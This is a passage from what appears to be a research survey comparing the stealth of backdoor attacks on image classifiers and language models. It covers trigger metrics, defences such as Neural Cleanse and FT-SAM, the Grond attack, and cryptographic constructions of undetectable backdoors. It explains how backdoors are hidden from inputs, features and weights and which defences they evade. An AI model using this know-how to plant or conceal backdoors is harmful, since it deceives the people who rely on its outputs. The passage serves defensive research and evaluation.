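perplexity = exp[−(1 / *n*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ)]

where *n* is the number of words or word pieces and *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th one after reading those before it. Lower values indicate more predictable text. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with a probability of 0.1, so that its perplexity is 10. Inserting "cf" with a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity to 23, assuming that the other probabilities stay the same. In a passage of 100 such words, the same insertion raises it only to 11. A long text can therefore hide a strange word from this metric, much as a large image hides a patch from PSNR.

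Perplexity does not measure whether the meaning has changed, so a fluent sentence about something else could score well. To compare the meaning of the original and modified text, researchers use BERTScore. It matches each word in one version with the most similar word in the other, using a language model's representations, and averages the similarities. A higher score is better for the attacker because it suggests that the meaning changed less. Researchers also count grammatical errors, which can expose clumsy insertions but not a well-formed sentence that is out of place.

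For triggers that the attacker inserts, Sheng and colleagues list a further metric:

(number of triggers needed × length of the trigger) / length of the text

If an attacker has to insert a one-word trigger twice in a 20-word text, the result is 0.1. The ratio measures how much text the attacker has to add but not how odd the addition looks, and it does not apply to synonyms or paraphrases.

Readers may also miss text triggers that software could find at once by checking character codes, such as letters replaced with lookalikes from another alphabet or added invisible control characters. Sheng and colleagues note that when researchers have asked people to distinguish human-written texts from altered ones, they have used few annotators and samples. Many papers do not test stealthiness at all. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, finds that most studies of text backdoors report only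 ASR and clean accuracy.

### Weight metrics for transformers

UCLC and TAC do not apply directly to transformers, which include most current language models and some image classifiers. Both metrics rely on the channels of a convolutional network, where each channel applies one fixed filter across the whole image. Transformers use attention, which combines information from different words or image regions in proportions that depend on the input. No single fixed matrix describes that step, so multiplying together the maximum stretch of each layer no longer gives a valid bound.

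A researcher would have to decide what to measure in place of a channel. Tajalli and colleagues suggest attention heads (units that each combine information in their own way), neurons or blocks of layers. TAC would be easier to adapt because it needs only a unit's activations with and without the trigger. However, its values would not be comparable with those from convolutional networks. Tajalli and colleagues report feature metrics but no weight metrics for their image transformer.

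The ranking of attacks by feature footprint was similar for the two convolutional networks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) of 0.73, but the correlation was only 0.35 between ResNet18 and the transformer. Some attacks, including WaNet (22% ASR) and BppAttack (3%), largely failed on the transformer, so their small footprints there are not evidence that backdoors are better hidden in transformers.

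## Testing stealth against defences

Many papers also call an attack stealthy when known defences fail to stop it in tests. The results depend on the traces the attack leaves, but also on which defences the researchers chose, how they set them up and what access they gave the defender.

Detection defences flag suspicious training images, inputs or networks, while mitigation defences try to remove a backdoor from a network, whether or not anyone has found one. An attack that survives mitigation is durable but may still be easy to detect. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that data poisoning involves a trade-off between durability and stealth, because extra poisoned images make a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their defences countered all six poisoning attacks they tested while reducing accuracy by at most 2%. The defender needed trusted images amounting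 to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet.

### What defenders inspect

A defender who trains the network can screen the training data. One defence, CT, trains a network on the suspect data together with batches of clean images with random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning what ordinary objects look like. But the clean images contain no trigger, so the network still links the trigger to the target class. CT then flags every training image whose given label the network can still predict.

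Other defences check inputs as they reach a trained network. Scale-Up multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and flags the image if the predicted class stays the same, which tends to happen when the image contains a trigger.

A third approach reconstructs the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign other images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's features, which helps detect triggers, such as WaNet's, that aren't compact pixel patterns.

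Most defences that work on the weights try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. CLP prunes channels with an abnormally high UCLC, the bound on a channel's sensitivity. FT-SAM retrains the network on clean images with a method that reduces unusually large weights.

| What the defender inspects | Examples | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CT | The whole training set, control of training and some clean images |
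| Incoming inputs | Scale-Up | The network's predictions |
| Possible triggers | Neural Cleanse | The weights and some clean images |
| Features | FeatureRE | The weights, the activations and some clean images |
| Weights | CLP, FT-SAM | The weights; FT-SAM also needs clean images |

Recent defences have similar requirements. The method in *SCR* (2026) needs the full training set, control of training and a small set of trusted, labelled images. The detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) requires less, as it needs no images and only the ability to query the last part of the network.

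### Twelve attacks against nine repair methods

Xu and colleagues examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. They tested every attack against the nine mitigation defences, four of which prune the network and five of which fine-tune it. They tested the eight detection defences only on Grond, their own attack, and at most three others. Most of the defences received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data, and two received 5%.

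The main experiments used CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. Without a defence, all 12 attacks had an ASR above 90%. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as resisting a defence if its ASR stayed above 60%. The table shows the results for Grond and eight of the 12.

| Attack | ASR without a defence | Average ASR after pruning | Average ASR after fine-tuning | Defences resisted, out of nine |
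|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 34% | 30% | 2 |
| Blend | 100% | 40% | 62% | 4 |
| WaNet | 99% | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| BppAttack | 100% | 7% | 8% | 0 |
| Adap-Blend | 100% | 66% | 33% | 4 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 85% | 64% | 5 |
| DFST | 100% | 28% | 9% | 1 |
| DFBA | 100% | 5% | 55% | 2 |
| Grond | 98% | 92% | 93% | 9 |

None of the 12 earlier attacks resisted every defence. FT-SAM alone cut the ASR of all 12 to below 24%, and of ten to below 6%, while lowering clean accuracy by less than three percentage points. WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers are among the hardest to see, resisted none of the defences, whereas the plainly visible BadNets patch resisted two.

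To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured each channel's TAC, its response to the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few channels responded far more than the others. For ten of the attacks, setting those channels to zero removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. Defenders normally cannot measure TAC, but the result explains why pruning and fine-tuning work. The attacks hid the backdoor in the inputs or the features, but it remained concentrated in the weights.

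The finding is less general than it looks. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a different architecture, Narcissus still had an ASR of 83% after FT-SAM. AdvDoor, which used the same trigger as Grond, resisted all three defences tried there. Xu and colleagues also shortened FT-SAM's training on this dataset because its default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%.

### The claim for Grond

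Xu and colleagues describe Grond as the only attack in their comparison that is stealthy in inputs, features and weights. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate stayed at 80% or above against all nine mitigation defences. But Xu and colleagues also invented Grond, and they built it with such defences in mind. The attacker resets channels with an extreme UCLC throughout training, and CLP uses UCLC to choose which channels to prune, so it is unsurprising that Grond survives CLP. Its survival against pruning methods that choose channels differently is better evidence of stealth.

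Later measurements support the claim about weights. Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond 15 times and measured a TUP, their combined weight metric, between 1.68 and 1.87. The lowest value among 28 networks with other attacks was 3.61. The broader claim has weaker support, since Adap-Patch had the smallest footprint in the features. Grond also reached an ASR of 80% in only one configuration in their main experiments.

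Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them. The detectors flagged a backdoor in 26 of 300 checks. The experiment included no other attacks, so it does not show that Grond is harder to detect than other attacks. One detector, Unicorn, scored zero, but Xu and colleagues note that it tends to name every class as a target even when the network is clean, which makes it uninformative about any attack.

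At the 5% poisoning rate used for the main results, CT detected 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 0.5%, it detected only 90 of 250 and wrongly flagged 6,738 clean images, though it still detected every BadNets image. Grond's weakness to CT matters mainly if a customer demands to see the training data.

Grond's resistance also varied with the architecture. On DenseNet121, another common image classifier, FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to between 17% and 24%, depending on which network the attacker used to compute the trigger.

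### How defence papers choose their tests

If researchers mostly test defences on easy cases, a defence's reputation says little about whether evading it is difficult. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a critical review of the field, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. (All four of Grond's inventors are among the reviewers, so the review is not an independent check on their earlier work.)

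According to the review's conclusion, 73% of the defences were evaluated only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version. BadNets and Blend were the most common test attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had largely overlooked clean-label attacks, but gave no percentage. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of the attacks' stealthiness.

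The review is inconsistent about adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Its introduction says that researchers "almost never" test against them, but by its own count 58% of defences were tested this way, or 67% at the security conferences. The count is the better guide, though it still leaves more than two in five defences untested against adaptive attackers.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. The results varied greatly with the setup. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift, a data-screening defence, worked, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But Meta-Sift ruined the networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The next table compares its CIFAR-100 results with those of Trap and Replace, a defence applied during training.

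| Poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 | Meta-Sift: ASR | Meta-Sift: clean accuracy | Trap and Replace: ASR | Trap and Replace: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% | 55.2% |
| 1% | 22.7% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 12.2% | 17.9% | 53.3% |
| 20% | 68.3% | 9.1% | 17.5% | 48.4% |

Judged by ASR alone, Meta-Sift is the better defence at the lowest poisoning rate but much worse at the highest. This change may come partly from the mix of attacks, since the averages for 5% and 20% leave out Narcissus, which, as a clean-label attack, can poison at most 1% of this dataset.

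A defence's effectiveness also depended on the model's architecture. The Trap and Replace defence held the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on an image transformer. When Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets test ten times, the ASR fluctuated strongly between runs for more than half of the defences.

They used each defence's default settings, which is fair to all of them but probably made some look worse than they would after tuning. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that results are sensitive to metrics, protocols and assumptions, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that the success of defences for language models also depends on the type of attack.

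### What evading a list of defences proves

Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence that WaNet is exposed in the weights than that Grond is hidden there. An attack that evades 17 defences might still fail against another one, or against the same ones with different settings or datasets. But a single defence that removes a backdoor stops the attack for anyone who can run that defence.

The list is also public, so an attacker can design around it, as Grond's inventors did, and a defender can later design around the attack. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem for its detector, since the possible adaptive attacks are open-ended and someone may find one that hides better.

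These tests still matter to practitioners, who have to rely on the defences that exist. Someone who downloads an image classifier and runs Neural Cleanse on it should know that the program flagged only five of 20 Grond networks at a poisoning rate of 5%. It is equally useful to know when attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, anyone with 500 clean images could have used FT-SAM to disable all 12 of the older attacks without first checking whether the network had a backdoor. To help practitioners, a report has to give the false alarm rate on clean networks and the accuracy lost in repair.

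### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A proof can cover every possible defence, including those nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, borrowed their definition from cryptography. Let *h* be a classifier from an honest training procedure and *h*′ one from the attacker's procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in a feasible amount of time,

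|P(*D*(*h*) = 1) − P(*D*(*h*′) = 1)| is negligible

where *D* outputs 1 when it judges the classifier to be backdoored. In other words, the test raises the alarm almost equally often for both. Undetectability is "black-box" if *D* can only send inputs to the classifier and see the answers, and "white-box" if *D* also receives the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run any query.

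The black-box construction works for any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to the network that changes the answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who examines the weights.

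Their white-box constructions apply to much simpler networks. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a classifier with a single hidden layer:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ from the data. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure on the client's data but draws the random numbers from a different distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to an input that reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random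 graph.

These proofs have limits beyond the size of the networks. In the Fourier construction, the attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a person without the key can efficiently outperform this backdoor at producing adversarial examples, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

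Two papers from 2026 extend the guarantees to deeper networks. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is almost undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. However, the network must have a fixed random first layer, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unusually, the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

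In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on ordinary pretrained image classifiers in which the attacker adds random noise to the weights along with the backdoor. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a copy with only the noise, provided that sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem, is as hard as researchers believe. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The larger losses might put off a buyer who compared the network's accuracy with the original's. Comparing the weights with the original would also reveal the change, but not whether it was only noise.

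Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. The defender needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. A client could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them, which would block the white-box constructions. This second defence helps clients who only rent computing power more than those who also rely on the trainer's expertise.

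### Backdoors installed through labels

All of these guarantees require control over more than training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through poisoned labels cannot get a related kind of protection. The proof concerns the trigger rule, which decides whether an input activates the backdoor. The rule might be as simple as "the text contains this word" or depend on a secret key. In cryptography, the owner of a key can use a rule that nobody else can work out from examples, and Kaneko asked whether a backdoor could give an attacker the same advantage.

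The argument treats the attack itself as a way of learning the rule. Suppose the attacker has a set *S* of *m* examples, each labelled by whether it should activate the backdoor, and an efficient training procedure that turns *S* into a working backdoored network. A defender who has *m* labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure. To decide whether a new input *x* is a trigger, the defender computes

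*R*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

where *B* checks whether the newly trained network shows the backdoor behaviour on *x*. This reconstruction makes errors no more often than the attacker's own backdoor does. If the rule is learnable, the defender can therefore recover it with no more examples than the attacker used. If it is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and the defender the same number of examples. Each side's accuracy in the table is the average of its accuracy on triggers and its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so 50% is chance. The first two rules apply to lists of 16 numbers, and the other three come from published attacks on text.

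| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with 16 secret weights falls in a certain range | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word pattern (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the second rule, the models fitted over 80% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorized the labels without learning the rule.

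The proof assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and, most importantly, has enough correctly labelled examples of triggers. In practice, the defender may have no such examples. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing trigger reconstruction method, for rules that required up to ten strings to appear together. This worked as well as perfect labels for rules with one or two strings, but most runs with ten strings did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

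The proof also requires that the network learn the trigger rule only through the labels, and that the training inputs resemble those that later activate the backdoor. BadNets and Blend meet both conditions. Narcissus does not, because its labels are correct and the altered images carry the information about the trigger. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend use weaker triggers in training than at test time, so the proof does not cover them either.

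Reconstructing a rule from known triggers is also different from discovering that a network has a backdoor, so Kaneko's result does not show that every label-poisoning backdoor is detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of it, but they did not prove this. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) still lists provably undetectable poisoning triggers as an open challenge.

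### How the guarantee depends on access

The next table sets out what each proof assumes about the two sides.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | The weights and enough labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct any trigger rule that the attacker can install (Kaneko) |
| The finished network | Queries only | Undetectable for any classifier, if one-way functions exist (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
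| The random numbers used in training | The weights and the training data | Undetectable for certain one-layer networks, if lattice or graph problems are hard (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
| The weights of a pretrained classifier | The weights | Indistinguishable from a noisy copy of the original, if sparse PCA is hard (Choudhary and colleagues) |
| The random first layer of a deep network | The weights and unlimited computing power | Almost undetectable, for networks that meet the structural conditions (Bogdanov and colleagues) |

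An attacker gains protection by controlling something other than the labels, but a defender with more access to the network can weaken that protection. The signature check is undetectable through queries but may be obvious to someone who reads the weights. Running the training does not protect an attacker who installs the backdoor only through labels. Kaneko's proof still applies in that case because the information about the trigger still reaches the network through the labels.

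None of the proofs covers Grond. Its attacker has the kind of access that the undetectable constructions require, but the evidence that Grond is hard to detect comes only from experiments.

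## Combining the criteria and reading the ranking

A full comparison measures the access each attack needs, how often it succeeds, and the traces it leaves in inputs, features and weights. Attacks often rank differently on these measures, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how to combine them. Tajalli and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, measured all of this for ten attacks on four image datasets and three architectures. Their main comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks. Nine of the attacks were run at two poisoning rates on each dataset, which gives 72 networks. The tenth, DFBA, poisons no data, so it adds only one network per dataset.

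### Ten attacks in three places

The metrics have different units, so Tajalli and colleagues convert each measurement into a percentile among the networks trained on the same dataset. They then average the percentiles for each place and attack. A score of 0 means the smallest footprint, and 1 means the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Inputs | Features | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
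| BadNets | Training data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Training data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Training data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Training data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Training data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
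| DFBA | Trained network | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the inputs but the second-largest in the weights. Adap-Patch has the smallest footprint in the features, and Grond has the smallest in the weights. The scores are relative to the other networks in the study, so Grond's 0.19 does not mean that its backdoor is hard to find. Adding an eleventh attack could also change every score.

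Grond has a smaller footprint than Blend, Adap-Blend, Narcissus and DFST in all three places. Blend, Adap-Blend and Narcissus only poison data, so their attackers could not switch to Grond, which requires control of training. DFST is a fairer comparison because its attacker also controls training. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond left a smaller footprint than DFST on all 16 metrics, although its ASR was 92.9% and DFST's was 100%. Two attacks with the same access can therefore sometimes be ranked clearly by stealthiness.

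### How far the measures agree

Tajalli and colleagues also tested whether different metrics rank the networks in the same order. The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation between metrics, calculated within each dataset.

| | Inputs | Features | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | +0.69 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Features | | +0.61 | +0.42 |
| Network weights | | | +0.50 |

Metrics that measure an attack's footprint in the same place (inputs, features or weights) agree fairly well, but a small footprint in the inputs does not predict a small one in the features or weights. Some of the agreement is automatic, because three metrics derive from others or use the same data. Removing those three reduced the gap between agreement within places and agreement across them from 0.50 to 0.35.

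The negative correlation between inputs and weights suggests that triggers that are harder to detect in the inputs are easier to detect in the weights, but the evidence for this is weak. Networks with the same attack are not independent observations, so Tajalli and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole attacks. With all datasets combined, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.07. The evidence is stronger for the positive correlation between features and weights, which was +0.35, with an interval from +0.20 to +0.49.

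*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise finds no positive relationship between how well a trigger is hidden from view and how well the backdoor is hidden inside the network. But BadNets scores as well hidden internally on the paper's information-theoretic measure, whereas Tajalli and colleagues found that it leaves large footprints in both features and weights.

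### Removing the failed attacks

A failed backdoor leaves few traces in the features and weights, so Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings without the weakest attacks. Removing networks with an ASR below 60% left 61 of the 76, and removing those below 80% left 51. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in their respective places both times. The correlation between inputs and weights became slightly more negative, at −0.32 with the 60% limit, so failed attacks do not explain the negative correlation.

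However, the winners in features and weights had very few successful networks. Adap-Patch reached 60% in two of its eight networks and 80% in one. Grond reached 60% in five and 80% in one. Adap-Patch's low average in the features therefore comes mostly from backdoors that worked poorly.

To check the two surviving results, the researchers trained each of those networks 14 more times. Adap-Patch's silhouette score, which measures how separate clean and triggered images are in the network's features, was between 0.02 and 0.20 in every run. The lowest score among 28 networks with other attacks was 0.37, but those networks had a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 0.3% for Adap-Patch, and none used Narcissus. At 0.3%, Blend scored 0.276 and Narcissus −0.007 in the main experiments. The extra runs show that Adap-Patch's score is consistently low, but not that it is the lowest when every attacker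 poisons equally few images.

Success and stealthiness conflict more in the features and weights than in the input. BppAttack and DFBA combined very small input footprints with an ASR close to 100%, but the smallest footprints in the features and weights came with lower ASRs. The network with the smallest feature footprint, Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, had an ASR of only 41.6%.

### Checking footprints against defences

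If footprints matter in practice, defences should do better against attacks that leave larger ones. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A simple correlation could mislead, because an attack that barely worked looks easy to stop. Before correlating footprints with defence results, they therefore subtracted the part of each that the dataset and the original ASR could predict.

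The link between a metric and a defence's results was strongest when both examined the same space (input, feature or weight). Input metrics were most closely related to the results of defences that reconstruct triggers, feature metrics to those of detectors of poisoned samples, and weight metrics to those of pruning and repair. No metric predicted the results of all ten defences.

This is reasonable evidence that defences can exploit the measured traces. But ten attacks and two datasets provide few independent cases, and the adjustment does not account for other differences between the attacks, such as attacker access. Tajalli and colleagues treat the check as supplementary.

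### Five attacks that only poison data

Their tables also allow a narrower comparison between attacks that all work and require similar access. Five of the ten attacks only poison training data, and all five had an ASR above 87% on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images (a poisoning rate of 0.3%). The table shows one metric for each place, and lower numbers mean smaller footprints. The *ℓ*₂ norm is the norm of the trigger that activates the backdoor after training.

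| Attack | ASR | *ℓ*₂ | Silhouette score | Trigger-activated change (TAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.84 | 0.355 | 8.03 |
| Blend | 94.8% | 4.92 | 0.276 | 4.30 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% | 4.97 | 0.149 | 4.58 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.050 | 3.94 |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | 9.98 | −0.007 | 2.15 |

From top to bottom, *ℓ*₂ rises and the silhouette score falls at every step, so the two criteria rank the attacks in exactly opposite orders. No attack is therefore stealthier than another in both the inputs and the features.

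Among attacks with an ASR above 80%, the same reversal appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. BadNets, Blend and Adap-Blend exceed that threshold on both datasets, and Narcissus also exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet. Only BadNets does so on Imagenette, so no comparison is possible there.

TAC, which measures how strongly the network's channels respond to the trigger, ranks the attacks in the same order as the silhouette score, except that Blend and Adap-Blend swap places. If TAC replaced the silhouette score, Blend would beat Adap-Blend on both measures, but their TAC values differ by only 6%, well within the usual variation between training runs. Adding TAC as a third measure still leaves no winner in any pair, because an attack has to beat the other on every measure, and none does so on the original two. The TAC order also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, BadNets had the lowest TAC of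 the three successful attacks.

The choice of input metric matters more. Narcissus has the smallest *ℓ*∞, the largest change to any single value, at 0.188, just below Blend at 0.191. With this metric, Narcissus would have the smallest footprint on all three measures and rank first. But its trigger is about 41 times as large as the BadNets patch by *ℓ*₁, the total change.

The result also depends on which images the evaluator measures, because three of the attacks use fainter triggers in training than at test time. In the poisoned training images, *ℓ*₂ is 2.06 for Adap-Patch, 2.63 for Adap-Blend, 2.84 for BadNets, 3.43 for Narcissus and 4.92 for Blend. With these values, Adap-Patch beats BadNets, Blend and Adap-Blend on both *ℓ*₂ and the silhouette score. The trade-off between the two measures is therefore much smaller for someone who inspects the training set than for someone who screens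 inputs after deployment.

The comparison would no longer be valid at a poisoning rate of 5%. ASR falls to 30.1% for Adap-Patch and 53.9% for Adap-Blend, so their footprints would partly reflect how often the attacks fail. Narcissus still succeeds every time, but its silhouette score rises to 0.491, close to the 0.507 of BadNets.

Even these five attackers do not have identical access, since Narcissus leaves the labels alone and the others change at least some of them.

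### How the weighting decides the winner

A total score hides these conflicts and depends on how the measures are weighted. The table ranks the five attacks from 1 (quietest) to 5 on each measure and averages the ranks in two ways. One average weights all three measures equally, and the other gives 70% of the weight to *ℓ*₂ and 15% to each of the others.

| Attack | Ranks by *ℓ*₂, silhouette score and TAC | Equal shares | 70% for *ℓ*₂ |
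|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1, 5, 5 | 3.67 (fifth) | 2.20 (first) |
| Blend | 2, 4, 3 | 3.00 (third) | 2.45 (second) |
| Adap-Blend | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 (fourth) | 3.15 (third) |
| Adap-Patch | 4, 2, 2 | 2.67 (second) | 3.40 (fourth) |
| Narcissus | 5, 1, 1 | 2.33 (first) | 3.80 (fifth) |

BadNets moves from last place to first, swapping places with Narcissus. Neither choice of weights is wrong in itself. Giving *ℓ*₂ more weight might suit a system in which people look at incoming images but nobody examines the network.

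Ranks also discard the size of the differences. An alternative is to rescale each measure so that the quietest attack scores 0 and the loudest 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The next table shows which attack comes first under each method. The silhouette score and TAC share the rest of the total equally.

| Share given to *ℓ*₂ | First place using ranks | First place using rescaled values |
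|---|---|---|
| One third | Narcissus | Narcissus |
| 40% | Narcissus | Adap-Patch |
| 50% | Blend | Adap-Blend |
| 70% | BadNets | BadNets |

Each of the five attacks ranks first under at least one formula in this table, although the measurements are the same throughout. An author could therefore promote any of them by choosing a plausible formula that ranks it first.

One place can also get more influence by accident. Of the 16 metrics that Tajalli and colleagues use, ten concern the inputs, so a plain average would give the inputs 62.5% of the weight. Rankings of language models have the same problem. According to *BenchScope* (2026), removing one of the six tests behind a ranking dropped the leading model to fourth, even though one of the remaining tests measured almost the same thing.

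Some total scores are less fragile. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models by the average of nine metrics, and removing any one metric hardly changed the order (the lowest Kendall's *τ*, another rank correlation, was 0.974). But *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recalculated a competition's ranking under many settings and found an average *τ* of only 0.61 with the official result. The paper recommends putting all parts of a score on a common scale or publishing the ranking under a range of weightings.

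The ten-attack comparison falls in between. If the features and network weights count equally, Grond has the best total until the inputs make up about 61% of the score, and BppAttack leads after that. But removing failed attacks changed the researchers' combined ranking more than their separate ones. With a minimum ASR of 80%, the combined ranking had a *τ* of 0.56 with the original, while each separate ranking had a *τ* of at least 0.76. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) advise using combined scores together with their separate indicators, and these results support doing the same for backdoors.

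### Missing repeats

Tajalli and colleagues trained most of their networks only once, always with the same target class. They repeated only BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, apart from the extra runs of Adap-Patch and Grond, so Adap-Blend and Narcissus have no repeats.

Adap-Blend's single silhouette score, 0.149, lies within the range of Adap-Patch's repeated runs. Another run could reverse their order, and Adap-Blend would then beat Adap-Patch on both *ℓ*₂ and the silhouette score. The two rankings of the five attacks are exact opposites for this set of networks, but they may not be for another.

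A ranking can also change between seeds even when the metric behind it is stable. DSWD, which measures the distance between clean and triggered features, typically varied by only 1.4%, but BadNets, Blend and BppAttack had such similar values that their order often changed.

Abad and colleagues recommend repeating each experiment and reporting the average with a measure of spread, although repeats take a lot of computing time. Their 2,798 successful experiments on defences needed more than 170 days of computing time.

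### Small images and other architectures

Tajalli and colleagues used images no larger than 80 × 80 pixels, so their study provides no direct evidence about full-size photographs. An attack that works on one dataset can fail on others. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on each of the other three datasets.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about relying on CIFAR-10. In vertical federated learning, organizations hold different information about the same people. For example, an insurer and a maker of fitness trackers might train a model together without either seeing the other's data. Researchers often simulate this by splitting up CIFAR-10 images, but real participants would not hold parts of the same small photograph.

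Zhao and colleagues tested nine attacks under the same settings on CIFAR-10 and five more realistic datasets. LMP had the highest ASR on CIFAR-10, but BackSplitVFL had the highest on three of the other five. LFBA's ASR was 26% on CIFAR-10, 8% on a dataset with 18 classes and 98% on one with two. On one dataset, almost all the attacks worked best when the target was the largest class. Tests on CIFAR-10 could not have revealed this because its classes are equal in size. The study covers different attacks from those of Tajalli and colleagues, but it shows that a ranking on CIFAR-10 can easily change on other datasets.

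Results also depend on the network's architecture. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that, at a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks whose pixel changes vary with the image, including WaNet and BppAttack, generally did worse on VGG-19, an older design, than on two newer ones. BadNets did especially well on VGG-19.

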